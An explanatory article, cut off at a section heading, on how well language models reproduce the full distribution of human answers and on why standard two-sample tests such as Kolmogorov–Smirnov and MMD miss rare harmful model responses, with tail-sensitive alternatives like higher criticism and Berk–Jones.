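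A model can pass without matching the size of the human effect. In one experiment, people forecast the next day's demand from past figures. They overreact to recent changes when demand is stable and underreact when it is unstable. The ideal reaction strength is 0 in the stable case and 0.94 in the unstable one. People's reactions had strengths of 0.59 and 0.89, and GPT-4's had 0.16 and 0.33. GPT-4 passes because it also overreacts in the first case and underreacts in the second, but it reacts far less than people in both.

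The full distributions fitted worse, and all 11 models were clearly some distance from people by the Wasserstein measure. To find out why, the researchers compared the gap in means with the gap in standard deviations (how far answers typically lie from their mean) for LLaMA-70B, one of the better models. In four of the nine experiments, the gap in standard deviations accounted for more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance. The gap in means mattered more in two experiments, and the other three were mixed. These shares are rough because two distributions can also differ in other ways.

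LLaMA-70B wasn't alone in clustering around a few values. In a stock-ordering experiment, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-72B and GPT-4 did so too.

One possible cause appears in the models' written reasoning. The researchers had another model read LLaMA-70B's reasoning and score it for "freezing", which means justifying the same decision round after round because the situation is uncertain. In many of the experiments, more freezing went with a larger gap in spread. People in the same position tend to chase the last result or change course after bad luck, so their decisions vary more. The link between freezing and the gap is only a correlation, and it depends on the second model's judgement.

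Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it answers doesn't reliably make its answers more like people's. It brought LLaMA-70B closer to people in five of the nine experiments, mainly by shifting the average, but did little to bring the spread closer. In *Beyond Averages*, the noodle-shopping study, it made the match slightly worse. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from people rose from 0.264 when models answered directly to 0.290 when they first followed a set reasoning format.

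### Models against a baseline that ignores the question

The noodle study also shows how to tell whether a distance is good or bad. Fifty-two Koreans in their twenties said in 2010 whether they would buy instant noodles, which of three brands they would choose, and how many packs they would take under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift. Ten models then answered for simulated shoppers with the same kinds of profile. The human data had never been public, so the models probably hadn't seen them in training.

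The researchers compared the models with two very simple predictors. One ignores the promotion and always gives the overall distribution of human answers. The other knows the average human answer for each promotion and gives it every time, with no variation at all. The results for the number of packs include these:

| Predictor | Average error in the mean (packs) | Average Wasserstein distance (packs) |
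|---|---|---|
| Overall human distribution, ignoring the promotion | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| Human mean for each promotion, every time | 0 | 2.67 |

No model beat the predictor that ignores the promotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, but its distance was more than twice that predictor's. The predictor in the last row has perfect means but one of the worst distributions, so comparing means can be badly misleading.

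*Beyond Averages* concludes that models can match human means well and still get the distribution wrong. That is true in principle, but the ten models tested didn't match the means especially well. Even Qwen3-VL-8B, which had the smallest error, did worse than ignoring the promotion would have. Llama-3.2-11B's figures are also inconsistent. Its mean error is 2.10 packs and its Wasserstein distance is 1.67, which is impossible if both come from the same answers, because the Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the gap in means. Small differences in the table therefore deserve little weight.

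The baseline was also hard to beat because it uses the human answers themselves, and the promotions didn't change people's quantities much. The promotion made a bigger difference when people chose a brand, and five of the ten models did better than the baseline on that task.

The question of whether to buy anything is the most interesting one for studying rare answers. People said yes about 95% of the time. Four of the models said yes under every promotion, so they missed the roughly 5% of answers in which people declined. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence from people was still only 0.025.

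### Splitting the distance into location, spread and shape

Ahn and colleagues cover more ground than the noodle study and separate the sources of error more carefully.

 

The method uses a version of the Wasserstein distance called Wasserstein-2, which averages the squares of the distances that probability has to move. Its square splits exactly into three parts:

W₂² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)² + 2σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ)

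Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two means, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. For samples of equal size, ρ is the correlation between the two lists after sorting each from lowest to highest. The three terms measure differences in location, spread and shape.

In one example, the five human grades are 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40, and the five model grades are 20, 25, 35, 45 and 90. The means are 20 and 43, and the standard deviations are about 13 and 25. The squared distance between the two sets is 715. Most of it, 529, comes from the model's higher mean, while the difference in spread contributes 144 and the difference in shape 42.

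Ahn and colleagues applied this to four public datasets. The spread ratio in the table is the model's standard deviation divided by the human one, and every figure is the median across questions. Because each median is calculated separately, the three shares don't add up to 100%.

| Dataset | Model | Spread ratio | Location | Spread | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy (133 questions) | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 16.9% | 35.8% | 32.6% |
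| Twin-2K-500 (49 questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 | 36.6% | 25.5% | 31.9% |
| SocSci210 (556 outcomes) | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 0.49 | 22.3% | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| ANES (4 questions) | GPT-3 | 0.99 | 40.0% | 3.9% | 59.5% |

In the three larger datasets, the models' answers had roughly half to two thirds of the human spread. GPT-3 matched the human spread on the political survey ANES, but that comparison used only four questions, which is too few to conclude much.

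Shape accounts for about a third of the squared distance in the larger datasets, so stretching the model's answers to the human width wouldn't make them match. Part of the difference in shape is skewness, or how lopsided a distribution is. The researchers squeezed the human answers to each question to match the model's mean and spread. In the Megastudy, the skewness of these squeezed answers had a correlation of 0.75 with the skewness of the original human answers, compared with 0.40 for the model's own answers. In SocSci210, the model's correlation was about zero, so knowing which end of the scale held people's unusual answers was almost no help in predicting where the model's would be.

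Some of the missing spread comes from the way the researchers collected the answers. In the three larger datasets, the models ran at temperature zero, which makes them pick the most likely next word each time, so only differences between the simulated people could produce different answers. Real people also change their answers over time. When participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 39% of the variance in how they differed from the average answer was noise. A model that predicted the stable 61% perfectly and added no noise would have a spread ratio of about 0.78, the square root of 0.61. A model that predicts individuals therefore shouldn't be expected to reach 1, though the observed 0.58 is still too narrow.

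A spread ratio near 1 doesn't show that a model resembles people, either. After other researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on participants' earlier answers, its spread ratio in the Megastudy rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But the typical error in its mean answer to a question also rose, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

### Where models are not simply narrower

Nieth and colleagues generated every text at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, so temperature zero can't explain their results. They studied register, the way language varies with the situation, for example between a news report and a chat among friends. They gave each of seven open models a description of the setting of a human text, such as its topic or the people speaking, and had it write a new text to fit. They then used MMD to compare the 67 linguistic features.

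The ranking of the models depended on the register. The Qwen models came closest in conversation, fiction and news, while Apertus 70B, a fully open model, came closest in academic writing and how-to articles. Larger models didn't always come closer, since the Qwen models had 8 and 32 billion parameters and two of the other models had 70 billion. Showing a model up to three human examples usually helped only a little.

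The researchers measured variety by adding up the variances of all 67 features. The models generally varied less than people in four registers, although Apertus 70B and Llama 8B fell within the human range for academic writing. In spoken conversation, the models varied more than people but still imitated that register badly.

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models rate the likelihood of one statement given another, from 0 to 100. It used 210 pairs of statements, such as "A drought occurred in the region" and "The crops perished", made by splitting each of 105 items from an existing test of commonsense reasoning into two pairs. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely the second statement in each pair was given the first. Eight reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they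 answer, rated each pair 30 times.

On any one pair, the models' ratings almost never varied more than people's, and Gemini 3's varied less on all 210 pairs. Across the whole set, though, the models' ratings were more extreme than people's, tending to fall near the ends of the scale rather than in the middle. The models agreed with people best on pairs that people found very likely or very unlikely, and worst on pairs they were uncertain about.

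The comparison is also between a group of people and one model that answers many times. Some of the variation in the human answers comes from differences between people, and one person who answered 30 times would presumably vary less than 30 people do. A model whose answers vary less than a population's may still vary more than a typical person's.

### How far apart are people from each other?

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* uses the human data to judge how large a distance is. Its first study covers 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one measuring belief in a just world (the idea that people generally get what they deserve) and the other measuring gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. The study simulates all 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the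 prompt, and whether the questions came together or separately.

The yardstick comes from splitting the 85 people at random into two halves, measuring the Wasserstein distance between the halves, and repeating this 2,000 times. The distances are fractions of the full scale:

| Questionnaire | Between halves of the human data | Middle 95% | Between people and models, on average | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
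| Belief in a just world | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Gut feelings | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

Scores on the just-world questionnaire can differ by up to 30 points. Two halves of the human sample were about 1.5 points apart, while the average simulation was nearly 6 points from the people it was meant to represent.

The ranges overlap, so some simulations were as close to the human data as one half of that data was to the other. A researcher could pick one of these simulations and report a human-like model. But simulations that did well on one questionnaire were hardly more likely to do well on the other (the correlation was 0.12, and its confidence interval included zero). If a researcher tries 252 set-ups, a good result from one of them may only be due to chance.

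The difference between the two human halves is also a rather lenient benchmark for the models. Each half contains only 42 or 43 people, while the comparison with a model usually involves about 85 on each side, and smaller samples differ more by chance. Two human samples of 85 would probably differ by about 30% less than the halves did.

Splitting one sample also leaves out the differences that arise when another team recruits other people. The operations study avoids this by measuring the distance between human datasets from different sites. Kamath and colleagues recruited 30 new people to rate 30 of their pairs again. The new average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the first set, which is strong evidence that the averages are reproducible. They also found no significant differences between the two groups of people using KS tests, but this is weaker evidence because, with about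 30 people per group, the test does not detect gaps below about 0.36.

### How the measure can change the verdict

The security survey shows how much apparent agreement between models and people can depend on the measure. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* asks six models to reproduce the answers of 20 practitioners who deal with alarms in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. It uses two agreement scores: 1 − JSD, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square distance. Agreement looked high on the first score and poor for most models on the second.

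The two scores have different scales, so the drop alone doesn't prove much. But the ranking of the models also changed, which a difference in scale can't explain.

Suppose 60% of people choose the first answer to a question, 39% the second and 1% the third, while a model chooses them 55%, 35% and 10% of the time. The JSD score is 0.98, which looks excellent, but the chi-square score is 0.55, almost entirely because the model chooses the rare answer ten times as often as people do.

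If we swap the two shares, so that the third option gets 10% of the human answers and only 1% of the model's, the JSD score is still 0.98, because the measure treats the two distributions alike. The chi-square score rises to 0.92, because the formula divides each squared difference by the human share. This version of chi-square therefore penalises a model much more for giving a rare answer too often than for giving it too seldom. An evaluator who worries about rare harmful behaviour might want that, but the result depends heavily on the human share of the rare option. In a sample of 20, one person is 5%, and if nobody chose the option, the formula divides by zero.

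The surplus of rare answers in the security survey goes against the general pattern of too little variety. One reason may be that the prompts had each model answer for a whole group of experts with diverse viewpoints, which could lead it to give every option some support.

### Does narrower mean safer?

In surveys and decision experiments, the more common failure in the tails seems to be that models leave out things a minority of people do, such as declining to buy noodles or, in Wu and Shi's study, explaining a colleague's actions by malice. This may seem reassuring, since a model that stays closer to the typical answer than people do might also give fewer harmful answers.

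Changing the running example shows why that doesn't follow. The human severity grades still spread evenly from 0 to 50. Suppose 99% of the model's grades spread evenly from 15 to 35, and the other 1% are 90. The standard deviation is 14.4 for people and 8.7 for the model, a spread ratio of 0.60, which is close to what Ahn and colleagues found for GPT-4.1. The model looks much safer at a threshold of 40, because only 1% of its responses are above it, compared with 20% of people's. At a threshold of 60, 1% of the model's responses are still above it, but none of people's are.

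Without the harmful responses, the model's spread ratio would be only 0.40. The harmful 1% brings the ratio closer to 1, which makes the model look more human by this measure. The harmful responses also barely change the Wasserstein distance, which is 7.5 grade points without them and 7.7 with them, because nearly all of the distance comes from the narrow spread of the other 99%.

This example may not reflect how real models are built, because training that pushes a model towards standard answers might also remove harmful extremes. None of these studies tests that, and the operations experiments give some reason to doubt it. LLaMA-70B's answers were usually too concentrated, but at high temperatures it was prone to extreme outputs that put its answers very far from people's, so a narrow distribution at one setting didn't guarantee a narrow one at another.

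Researchers may also remove the strangest outputs before measuring anything. The analytic-flexibility study dropped 267 of its 21,420 simulated participants, or 1.2%, because a model refused to answer or produced incomplete or nonsensical output. This was reasonable for a study of questionnaire scores, and the paper acknowledges that such failures are part of a model's performance. But the Wasserstein distances describe only the remaining answers. A safety evaluator who cleaned the data in the same way could discard a harmful reply because it was in the wrong format.

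## Why do the standard tests miss differences in rare events?

In the running example, ten of the model's 1,000 responses have a severity grade of 90, and none of the 1,000 human responses has a grade above 50. Anyone who read the model's ten worst responses would see the problem at once. Yet across many pairs of random samples like these, the KS test would reject equality only about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a model that matched people perfectly. The other standard tests have the same basic weakness because they compare whole distributions, and changing 1% of the responses leaves the other 99% as they were.

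### The gap can't exceed the excess rate

Let F(x) be the probability that a human response has a grade of x or lower. G(x) is the same probability for the model's responses as a whole, and R(x) is the probability for its harmful responses alone. The mixture formula gives G = (1 − ε)F + εR, so

F(x) − G(x) = ε × [F(x) − R(x)]

F and R are probabilities, so they can't differ by more than 1, and the gap between people and the model can't be larger than ε. In the running example, the gap reaches that limit of 0.01 between grades 50 and 90, where F is 1 and R is 0. Making the harmful responses worse wouldn't widen the gap. If they were graded 45, inside the human range, the largest gap would shrink to 0.009.

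With n responses on each side, the KS test rejects at the 5% level when the gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). For n = 1,000 this is 0.061, six times the real gap. The real gap reaches the critical value when

n = 2 × 1.36²/ε² ≈ 3.7/ε²

| Excess rate ε | Responses needed on each side | Harmful responses the model would give |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 370 | 37 |
| 0.01 | 37,000 | 370 |
| 0.001 | 3.7 million | 3,700 |
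| 0.0001 | 370 million | 37,000 |

As the last column shows, if one response in 10,000 is harmful, the model would have produced about 37,000 harmful responses by the time the KS test could be expected to detect the difference.

The formula slightly overestimates the sample size needed, because chance gaps elsewhere on the scale sometimes push the statistic over the critical value with smaller samples. In the running example, the test would have 80% power at around 33,000 responses per side instead of 37,000. But the required sample size still grows with the inverse square of the excess rate, so a tenfold drop in that rate requires a hundred times as much data.

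Model responses are cheap, but even a huge number of them only partly makes up for a small human sample. With n human responses and unlimited model responses, the critical value falls only to 1.36/√n, so the evaluator still needs about 1.85/ε² human responses to detect an excess rate of ε. That is 18,500 human responses for an excess rate of 1%, and 185 million for one in 10,000.

### One threshold for the whole scale

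The KS test applies the same critical value at every grade. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (Konstantinou, Mrkvička and Myllymäki, 2024) describes how to show this by plotting the difference between the two empirical distribution functions with a band of constant width around zero. The test rejects if the curve leaves the band anywhere.

A constant width is a poor fit to the way chance works. If the two distributions are equal, the variance of the gap at grade x is

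2 × F(x)[1 − F(x)]/n

F(1 − F) is largest at the median, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at both ends. With 1,000 responses on each side, the standard deviation of the gap is about 0.022 at the median and 0.0044 at the 99th percentile. The critical value of 0.061 is therefore 2.7 standard deviations at the median and nearly 14 at the 99th percentile. Chance will occasionally produce a gap that large at the median, but practically never at the 99th percentile.

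In the running example, the pooled distribution function is 0.995 between grades 50 and 90, so the standard deviation there is about 0.003. The gap of 0.01 is more than three standard deviations. An evaluator who had planned to check only that region would have good evidence of a difference, so a direct comparison of counts can detect a difference that the KS test misses. The KS test misses it because its critical value has to allow for the much larger chance gaps near the median.

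Gontscharuk, Landwehr and Finner (2016), in *Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels*, calculate how much the KS test's sensitivity varies across a distribution. They consider the simpler case of comparing one sample with a fully known distribution, which is like having unlimited human data. When the sample is sorted from lowest to highest, the local level of each position is the probability that the value there triggers a rejection if the null hypothesis is true. For a one-sided KS test at the 5% level, the local level in large samples is about 0.7% at the median and about 0.002% at the 90th percentile.

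The local level is exactly zero for the most extreme values. In a sample of n, roughly the last 1.22√n values in the tail of interest can never cause a rejection by themselves, which is 38 values for 1,000 responses. The running example has only ten harmful responses, so they couldn't cause a rejection by themselves even if the evaluator knew the human distribution perfectly.

Goldman and Kaplan (2017), in *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values*, give an example of the KS test missing extreme values. The null hypothesis is that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a single value above one million would refute it. They construct a sample of 20 in which five values exceed one million, and the KS test doesn't reject the null hypothesis even at the lenient 10% level (p = 0.14).

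A larger sample doesn't fix this. With 200,000 values, of which 500 exceed one million, the largest gap is 500/200,000, or 0.0025, and the p-value is 0.16. In this example, the other values fit the null hypothesis almost perfectly by construction. In real data, chance gaps near the middle would sometimes cause a rejection, but the 500 impossible values would have little to do with it.

### The other tests on the same 1,000 responses

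The KS test is an easy target because it uses only the largest gap. Here is how the other measures do on the running example:

| Measure | Effect of the harmful 1% | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| KS gap | 0.01 | 0.061, the 5% critical value |
| Cramér–von Mises | adds 0.017 | 0.46, the 5% critical value |
| Anderson–Darling | adds 0.24 | 2.5, the 5% critical value |
| Mann–Whitney probability | 0.505 | 0.525, the 5% critical value |
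| Best possible classifier | 50.5% accuracy | 52.6%, the 5% critical value with 1,000 test responses |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.65 points | 0.70 points, the average from chance alone |
| MMD² (Gaussian kernel) | 0.00016 | 0.00088, the average from chance alone |

The Cramér–von Mises test adds up squared gaps, and each gap is at most ε, so the difference raises the statistic by an amount proportional to nε². Here the increase is nε²/6, or 0.017. The statistic averages 0.17 even when there is no difference, so an increase of 0.017 is too small to distinguish from random variation.

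The Mann–Whitney test and the classifier miss rare harmful responses for a similar reason. A harmful response outranks every human response, but the ordinary response it replaces would already have outranked half of them. The probability that the model's grade is higher than the human's therefore rises by only ε/2. The best possible classifier is also only ε/2 more accurate than guessing, and it would need about 27,000 test responses to have an even chance of a significant result.

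*Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) demonstrates the Mann–Whitney rank-sum test's weakness with tails in a simulation. It compares samples of 30 from two normal distributions with the same mean but different spreads. Over 500 repetitions, the rank-sum test had much less power than tests that compared the samples' 80th percentiles. This case differs a bit from a rare harm, because the wider distribution has extra values at both ends, which cancel out in the ranking. Rare harms don't cancel out this way, but their effect on the ranking is still tiny.

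### What the extra weight in Anderson–Darling buys

AD gives more weight to gaps near the ends of the scale, so it should do better on rare events. In the running example, the weight reaches about 200 at the top of the human range and is 4 at the median.

But few responses get these large weights, and AD adds only one term per response. About 100 of the 2,000 pooled responses have weights between roughly 10 and 20, about 50 between 20 and 40, and about 25 between 40 and 80. Each time the weight doubles, the number of responses halves, so each band adds about the same amount to the total. Making the harmful responses half as common adds only one more band.

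This is where the logarithm comes from. When the harmful responses all lie above the human range, they raise the expected value of A² by about

(n/2) × ε² × [ln(2/ε) − ½]

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.05 × 4.8, or 0.24. The formula assumes that the harmful responses have slightly different grades. If all ten are graded exactly 90, the figure is closer to 0.21. A² averages about 1 when the distributions are equal, and the test rejects when A² exceeds roughly 2.5.

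The average value of A² would reach the critical value at around 6,000 responses on each side, compared with 37,000 for the KS gap. At ε = 0.0001 the bracket grows from 4.8 to 9.4, and AD needs about 32 million responses instead of 370 million. Probably no evaluator can collect 32 million graded human responses, so AD's advantage makes no practical difference for events this rare.

### Distances that depend on severity

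The Wasserstein distance is the only measure in the table that fully accounts for how bad the harmful responses are. In the real difference, 1% of the probability moves from an average grade of 25 to a grade of 90, so the distance is 0.01 × 65 = 0.65 points. Two random samples of 1,000 human responses would differ by even more by chance, about 0.70 points on average.

A typical random pair of human and model samples would be about 1.15 points apart, because the chance gaps below grade 50 partly add to the real gap above it. That is larger than 0.70, but two human samples would be more than about 1.3 points apart one time in twenty, so the evaluator would usually still have no significant result.

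If severity had no upper limit and the harmful responses were graded 900, the distance would be 8.75 points, which would be easy to detect. On a scale that stops at 100, the distance cannot exceed 100ε. Chance differences shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the required sample again grows with 1/ε². The choice of scale therefore matters a great deal. A panel that grades a fatal mistake 90 and a moderate one 50 is treating the fatal one as less than twice as bad.

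### Why kernels have the same problem

Putting the mixture into the formula for MMD gives a simple result:

MMD²(human, model) = ε² × MMD²(human, harmful)

The Gaussian kernel is bounded, meaning its values have an upper limit. It gives every pair a similarity between 0 and 1, so the last term can't exceed 2, and MMD can't exceed about 1.41ε. Once a harmful response is so unlike the human ones that the similarity is close to zero, making it still more unusual has almost no effect on MMD.

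In the running example, suppose the bandwidth is the median distance between two human grades, about 14.6 points. The squared MMD between people and the harmful responses is then 1.56, which is close to the maximum. Multiplying by ε² reduces this to 0.00016. The version of the estimate that includes each response's similarity to itself would average 0.00088 even for two human samples of this size.

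Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, analyse this kind of mixture for large samples. They let the excess rate shrink as h/√N, where N is the total number of responses, and show that the power depends on h. Detecting a tenth of the excess rate with the same power therefore takes a hundred times as much data, as with KS. Their theory covers the case where people sometimes give the same kinds of harmful response, which is more realistic than the running example.

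Liu and Briol (2024) find the same limit in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, although their aim is to make the test tolerate a few bad data points. They study a close relative of MMD that compares a sample with a known mathematical model. They prove that, with a bounded kernel, contaminating a share ε of the data can move the distance by at most a constant times ε. If that share shrinks faster than 1/√n, the contamination eventually has no effect on how often the test rejects. Their experiments suggest that 1/√n is the true borderline.

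Liu and Briol also show that without the bound, which some common kernels don't provide, a single sufficiently extreme outlier can make their statistic arbitrarily large. So the bound makes the test insensitive to rare outliers. Liu and Briol count this as a merit, and it is one for someone whose sensors occasionally fail. A safety evaluator needs a test that is sensitive to outliers, because the occasional bad data point may be what the evaluation is meant to find.

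MMD has a second weakness when people do occasionally give harmful responses. In *On the Optimality of Kernel-Embedding Based Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, Balasubramanian, Li and Yuan (2017) break the difference between two distributions into components. The chi-squared distance weights all components equally, while MMD's weights fall towards zero for later components. MMD can therefore be tiny even when the chi-squared distance is large.

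Suppose that 0.01% of human responses and 1% of the model's fall in the harmful region. The chi-squared distance is about 0.0099²/0.0001, or 0.98, because it divides by the small human share. The squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel is at most about 0.0002. The hundredfold increase in the rate of harm has little effect on MMD, which depends on the absolute change of about one percentage point. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the plain MMD test is often far from optimal, and propose a modified version.

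### What simulations found

Simulation results are broadly consistent with the algebra. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) compares several two-sample tests on samples of 200 and 100, with a varying share of contaminated data in one of them. Over 2,000 simulations, the KS tests and one of the tests the paper proposes had the least power. Five other tests had roughly similar power.

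*Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Tests* (Linden, 2026) compares the tests in more detail. Its medical purpose is to check whether patients who received a treatment resemble those who didn't. The simulated scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and one group differs from the other in a chosen part of the distribution. In the tail scenario, scores around the 5th percentile move down and scores around the 95th move up, by as much as 50 points. In the central scenario, scores around the 25th and 75th percentiles shift by up to 6 points.

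Linden also ran the same scenarios with three groups, only one of which differs. These are the shares of 2,000 simulated datasets in which each test rejected at the 5% level, with 4,000 observations in total:

| Difference | Groups | KS | Cramér–von Mises | Anderson–Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 2 | 13.7% | 7.2% | 91.4% |
| Tail | 3 | 6.4% | 6.9% | 61.8% |
| Central | 2 | 99.6% | 82.8% | 91.2% |
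| Central | 3 | 98.4% | 57.9% | 71.4% |

In the three-group tail scenario, KS and Cramér–von Mises rejected the null hypothesis barely more often than they would have if there were no difference, while AD detected the difference more than half the time. Power is lower with three groups because the extra group makes a large statistic more likely to arise by chance, which raises the critical value.

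AD also needed a lot of data. With 1,000 observations, its power to detect the tail difference was only 11.4% for two groups and 9.0% for three. The observations had unequal weights, so they provided only as much information as an equally weighted sample about 60% as large. When Linden made the weights more even in the three-group study, AD's power at 2,000 observations rose from 18.1% to 35.1%, but KS's power stayed at about 5%.

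These results don't justify high confidence in AD for safety work. Differences around the 5th and 95th percentiles are in the tail by ordinary standards, but they involve responses much more common than one in a hundred, let alone one in ten thousand. The formula for the running example is a better guide to what happens further out in the tail.

### The case for the standard tests

Statisticians designed the KS test to detect differences in the bulk of a distribution, and it does that well. If every grade in the running example rose by five points, the gap would be 0.10 over most of the scale, and 1,000 responses per side would almost always be enough to detect it.

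KS had the highest power of the three tests in both central scenarios in Linden's table. *A Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (2019) reports that when two distributions differed through sharp local changes in density, KS also beat the paper's new tests and all the commonly used nonparametric tests the researchers tried, though it doesn't print the figures for the commonly used tests. However, when Linden estimated the weights from the data instead of supplying them, AD was the strongest test even for central differences, with 78.2% power against 64.0% for KS.

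The KS test can also show where two distributions differ. Goldman and Kaplan prove that if an evaluator declares a difference at every grade where the gap exceeds the critical value, the chance of any false declaration is at most the chosen level. The Cramér–von Mises and AD statistics add up gaps across the whole scale, so a significant result doesn't show which grades differ.

Sometimes an evaluator doesn't care about rare differences. A social scientist who uses a model to estimate average support for a policy can tolerate a few garbled answers in a thousand, and might reasonably prefer a test that isn't sensitive to them.

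Any test that is made more sensitive in the tail has to give up some sensitivity elsewhere. Gontscharuk and colleagues prove that a test with a fixed false-positive rate, such as 5%, can't keep all its local levels (the chance of a false alarm at each point) above some positive constant as the sample grows. A larger sample has more points where a false alarm could occur, and the fixed rate has to be shared among them.

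## Which tests and measures are more sensitive to the tail?

An evaluator can make a comparison more sensitive to rare harm in two ways. One is to compare the whole distributions but give much more weight to differences in the tail. The other is to measure only the tail, for example by averaging the scores of the worst 1% of responses. Both help a lot in the running example, where ten of the 1,000 responses are harmful.

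### Dividing the gap by its standard error

Since the KS test holds every gap to the same critical value, the obvious repair is to divide each gap by its standard error, the typical size of a chance gap at that grade, and then take the largest ratio:

Z = max |F(x) − G(x)| / √(H(x)[1 − H(x)] × (n + m)/(nm))

As before, H is the pooled distribution function. Anderson and Darling proposed this version in 1952, along with the averaged one that is now named after them (Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman, 2013, *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*).

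In the running example, the gap between grades 50 and 90 is ε, and the pooled share above those grades is ε/2. With n responses on each side, the standard error is about √(ε/n), so the ratio is

ε / √(ε/n) = √(nε)

This ratio is the square root of the number of harmful responses. There are 10 here, so it is about 3.2. The sample an evaluator needs therefore grows with 1/ε, whereas for KS it grows with 1/ε².

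The critical value is roughly 3.3 if the test covers every grade in both directions, so 3.2 falls just short. Gontscharuk and colleagues calculate a similar figure, 3.27 standard errors, for comparing 1,000 responses with a fully known distribution. Keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5% limits the rate at each position to about 0.11%. Over many random samples, the evaluator would have slightly better than an even chance of a significant result, compared with 6% for KS. A one-sided test, which looks only for a model that is worse than people, has a critical value of about 3.0, which the example would exceed.

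| Excess rate ε | Responses needed on each side (KS) | Responses needed on each side (largest ratio) | Harmful responses in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37,000 | 1,100 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 3.7 million | 12,000 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 370 million | 120,000 | 12 |

These figures assume that no human responses fall in the harmful region. If 5% of human responses were above the threshold, the ratio in the example would fall from 3.2 to about 0.9, because chance alone would produce larger gaps there.

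The evaluator also pays for searching the whole scale. At a single threshold fixed in advance, 1.96 standard errors would be enough.

A more awkward problem is that a few extreme responses can decide the result. Suppose an evaluator compares 1,000 human responses with 100,000 from a model, since the model's are cheap, and the two distributions are in fact equal. There is a 1% chance that a person has the highest grade, which would make the ratio at that point 10. One person among the top seven is enough to push the ratio above 3.3, and this happens about 7% of the time, so this end of the scale alone pushes the false positive rate above 5%. A permutation test would restore the correct rate, but only by raising the critical value, which reduces power everywhere else. Goldman and Kaplan found the same imbalance in simulations, where dividing by the standard error moved too much of the test's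 sensitivity to the extremes instead of spreading it evenly.

### Higher criticism and Berk–Jones

Higher criticism is a close relative that starts from a large set of p-values. If nothing is going on, about 5% of them should be below 0.05, 1% below 0.01, and so on. The statistic looks for the point at which there are too many small ones:

HC = max √N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎[1 − p₍ᵢ₎])

N is the number of p-values and p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest. The search usually covers only about the smallest 10%. Among 1,000 p-values, two are expected to fall below 0.002 by chance. If ten do, the ratio is 5.7, even if none of the ten is remarkable by itself.

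To apply higher criticism to severity grades, an evaluator can give each model response a p-value equal to the probability that a human response is at least as bad. The statistic is then a one-sided version of the largest ratio, with the human distribution treated as known. It also misjudges the most extreme points for the same reason. Suppose 0.1% of human responses exceed some grade, and seven of the model's 1,000 do. If the model matched the human distribution, the expected count would be one, so the excess is about 6 standard errors. Under a normal distribution, the probability of such an excess would be about one in a billion. The actual probability of seven or more is about 8 in 100,000, because counts of rare events are skewed.

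The exact Berk–Jones statistic avoids this by using the actual probability. For the i-th highest response, with grade x, it computes

pᵢ = P(at least i of n human responses would reach grade x)

It does the same for unusually low grades and takes the smallest probability anywhere on the scale. With 1,000 responses, this probability has to be below about 0.00054 for a 5% two-sided test, so seven responses would be significant but six, at about 0.0006, would not. As Moscovich and colleagues explain, Berk and Jones proposed the statistic in 1979 with an approximation that was easier to compute at the time, which became known as the Berk–Jones statistic. The exact version gives every position the same chance of a false alarm.

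In theory, higher criticism and Berk–Jones are very good at finding rare differences. Suppose human scores follow a normal distribution, and one in 10,000 of a model's million responses is harmful, with a score drawn from the same distribution shifted upwards. Under the large-sample theory that Moscovich and colleagues use, no test can reliably detect a shift smaller than about 2.1 standard deviations. About 18,000 ordinary responses would score above that level, and only about 100 harmful ones would be scattered around it. Both statistics can detect shifts down to this limit even if the evaluator doesn't know the size of the shift or how rare it is. However, the result applies to very large samples and assumes that the evaluator knows the human distribution exactly.

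That assumption is a problem for other tail-weighted tests too. Meissner (2012), in *A Tail Sensitive Test for Cumulative Distribution Functions*, proposes a one-sided statistic that averages −ln(1 − F(x)ᵃ) over the responses and multiplies by a, where a larger a puts more weight on the upper tail. If an evaluator used a human sample for F, any response worse than the worst human one would make the statistic infinite. Meissner also says that the test's power still needs checking. Dowd (2020), in *A new ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic*, proposes a test that compares two samples directly, and reports that it has more power than earlier KS-type tests over a wide range of differences. But one of Dowd's simulations changes both the mean and the spread, which is much easier to detect than a rare harm.

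### Rare differences among many categories

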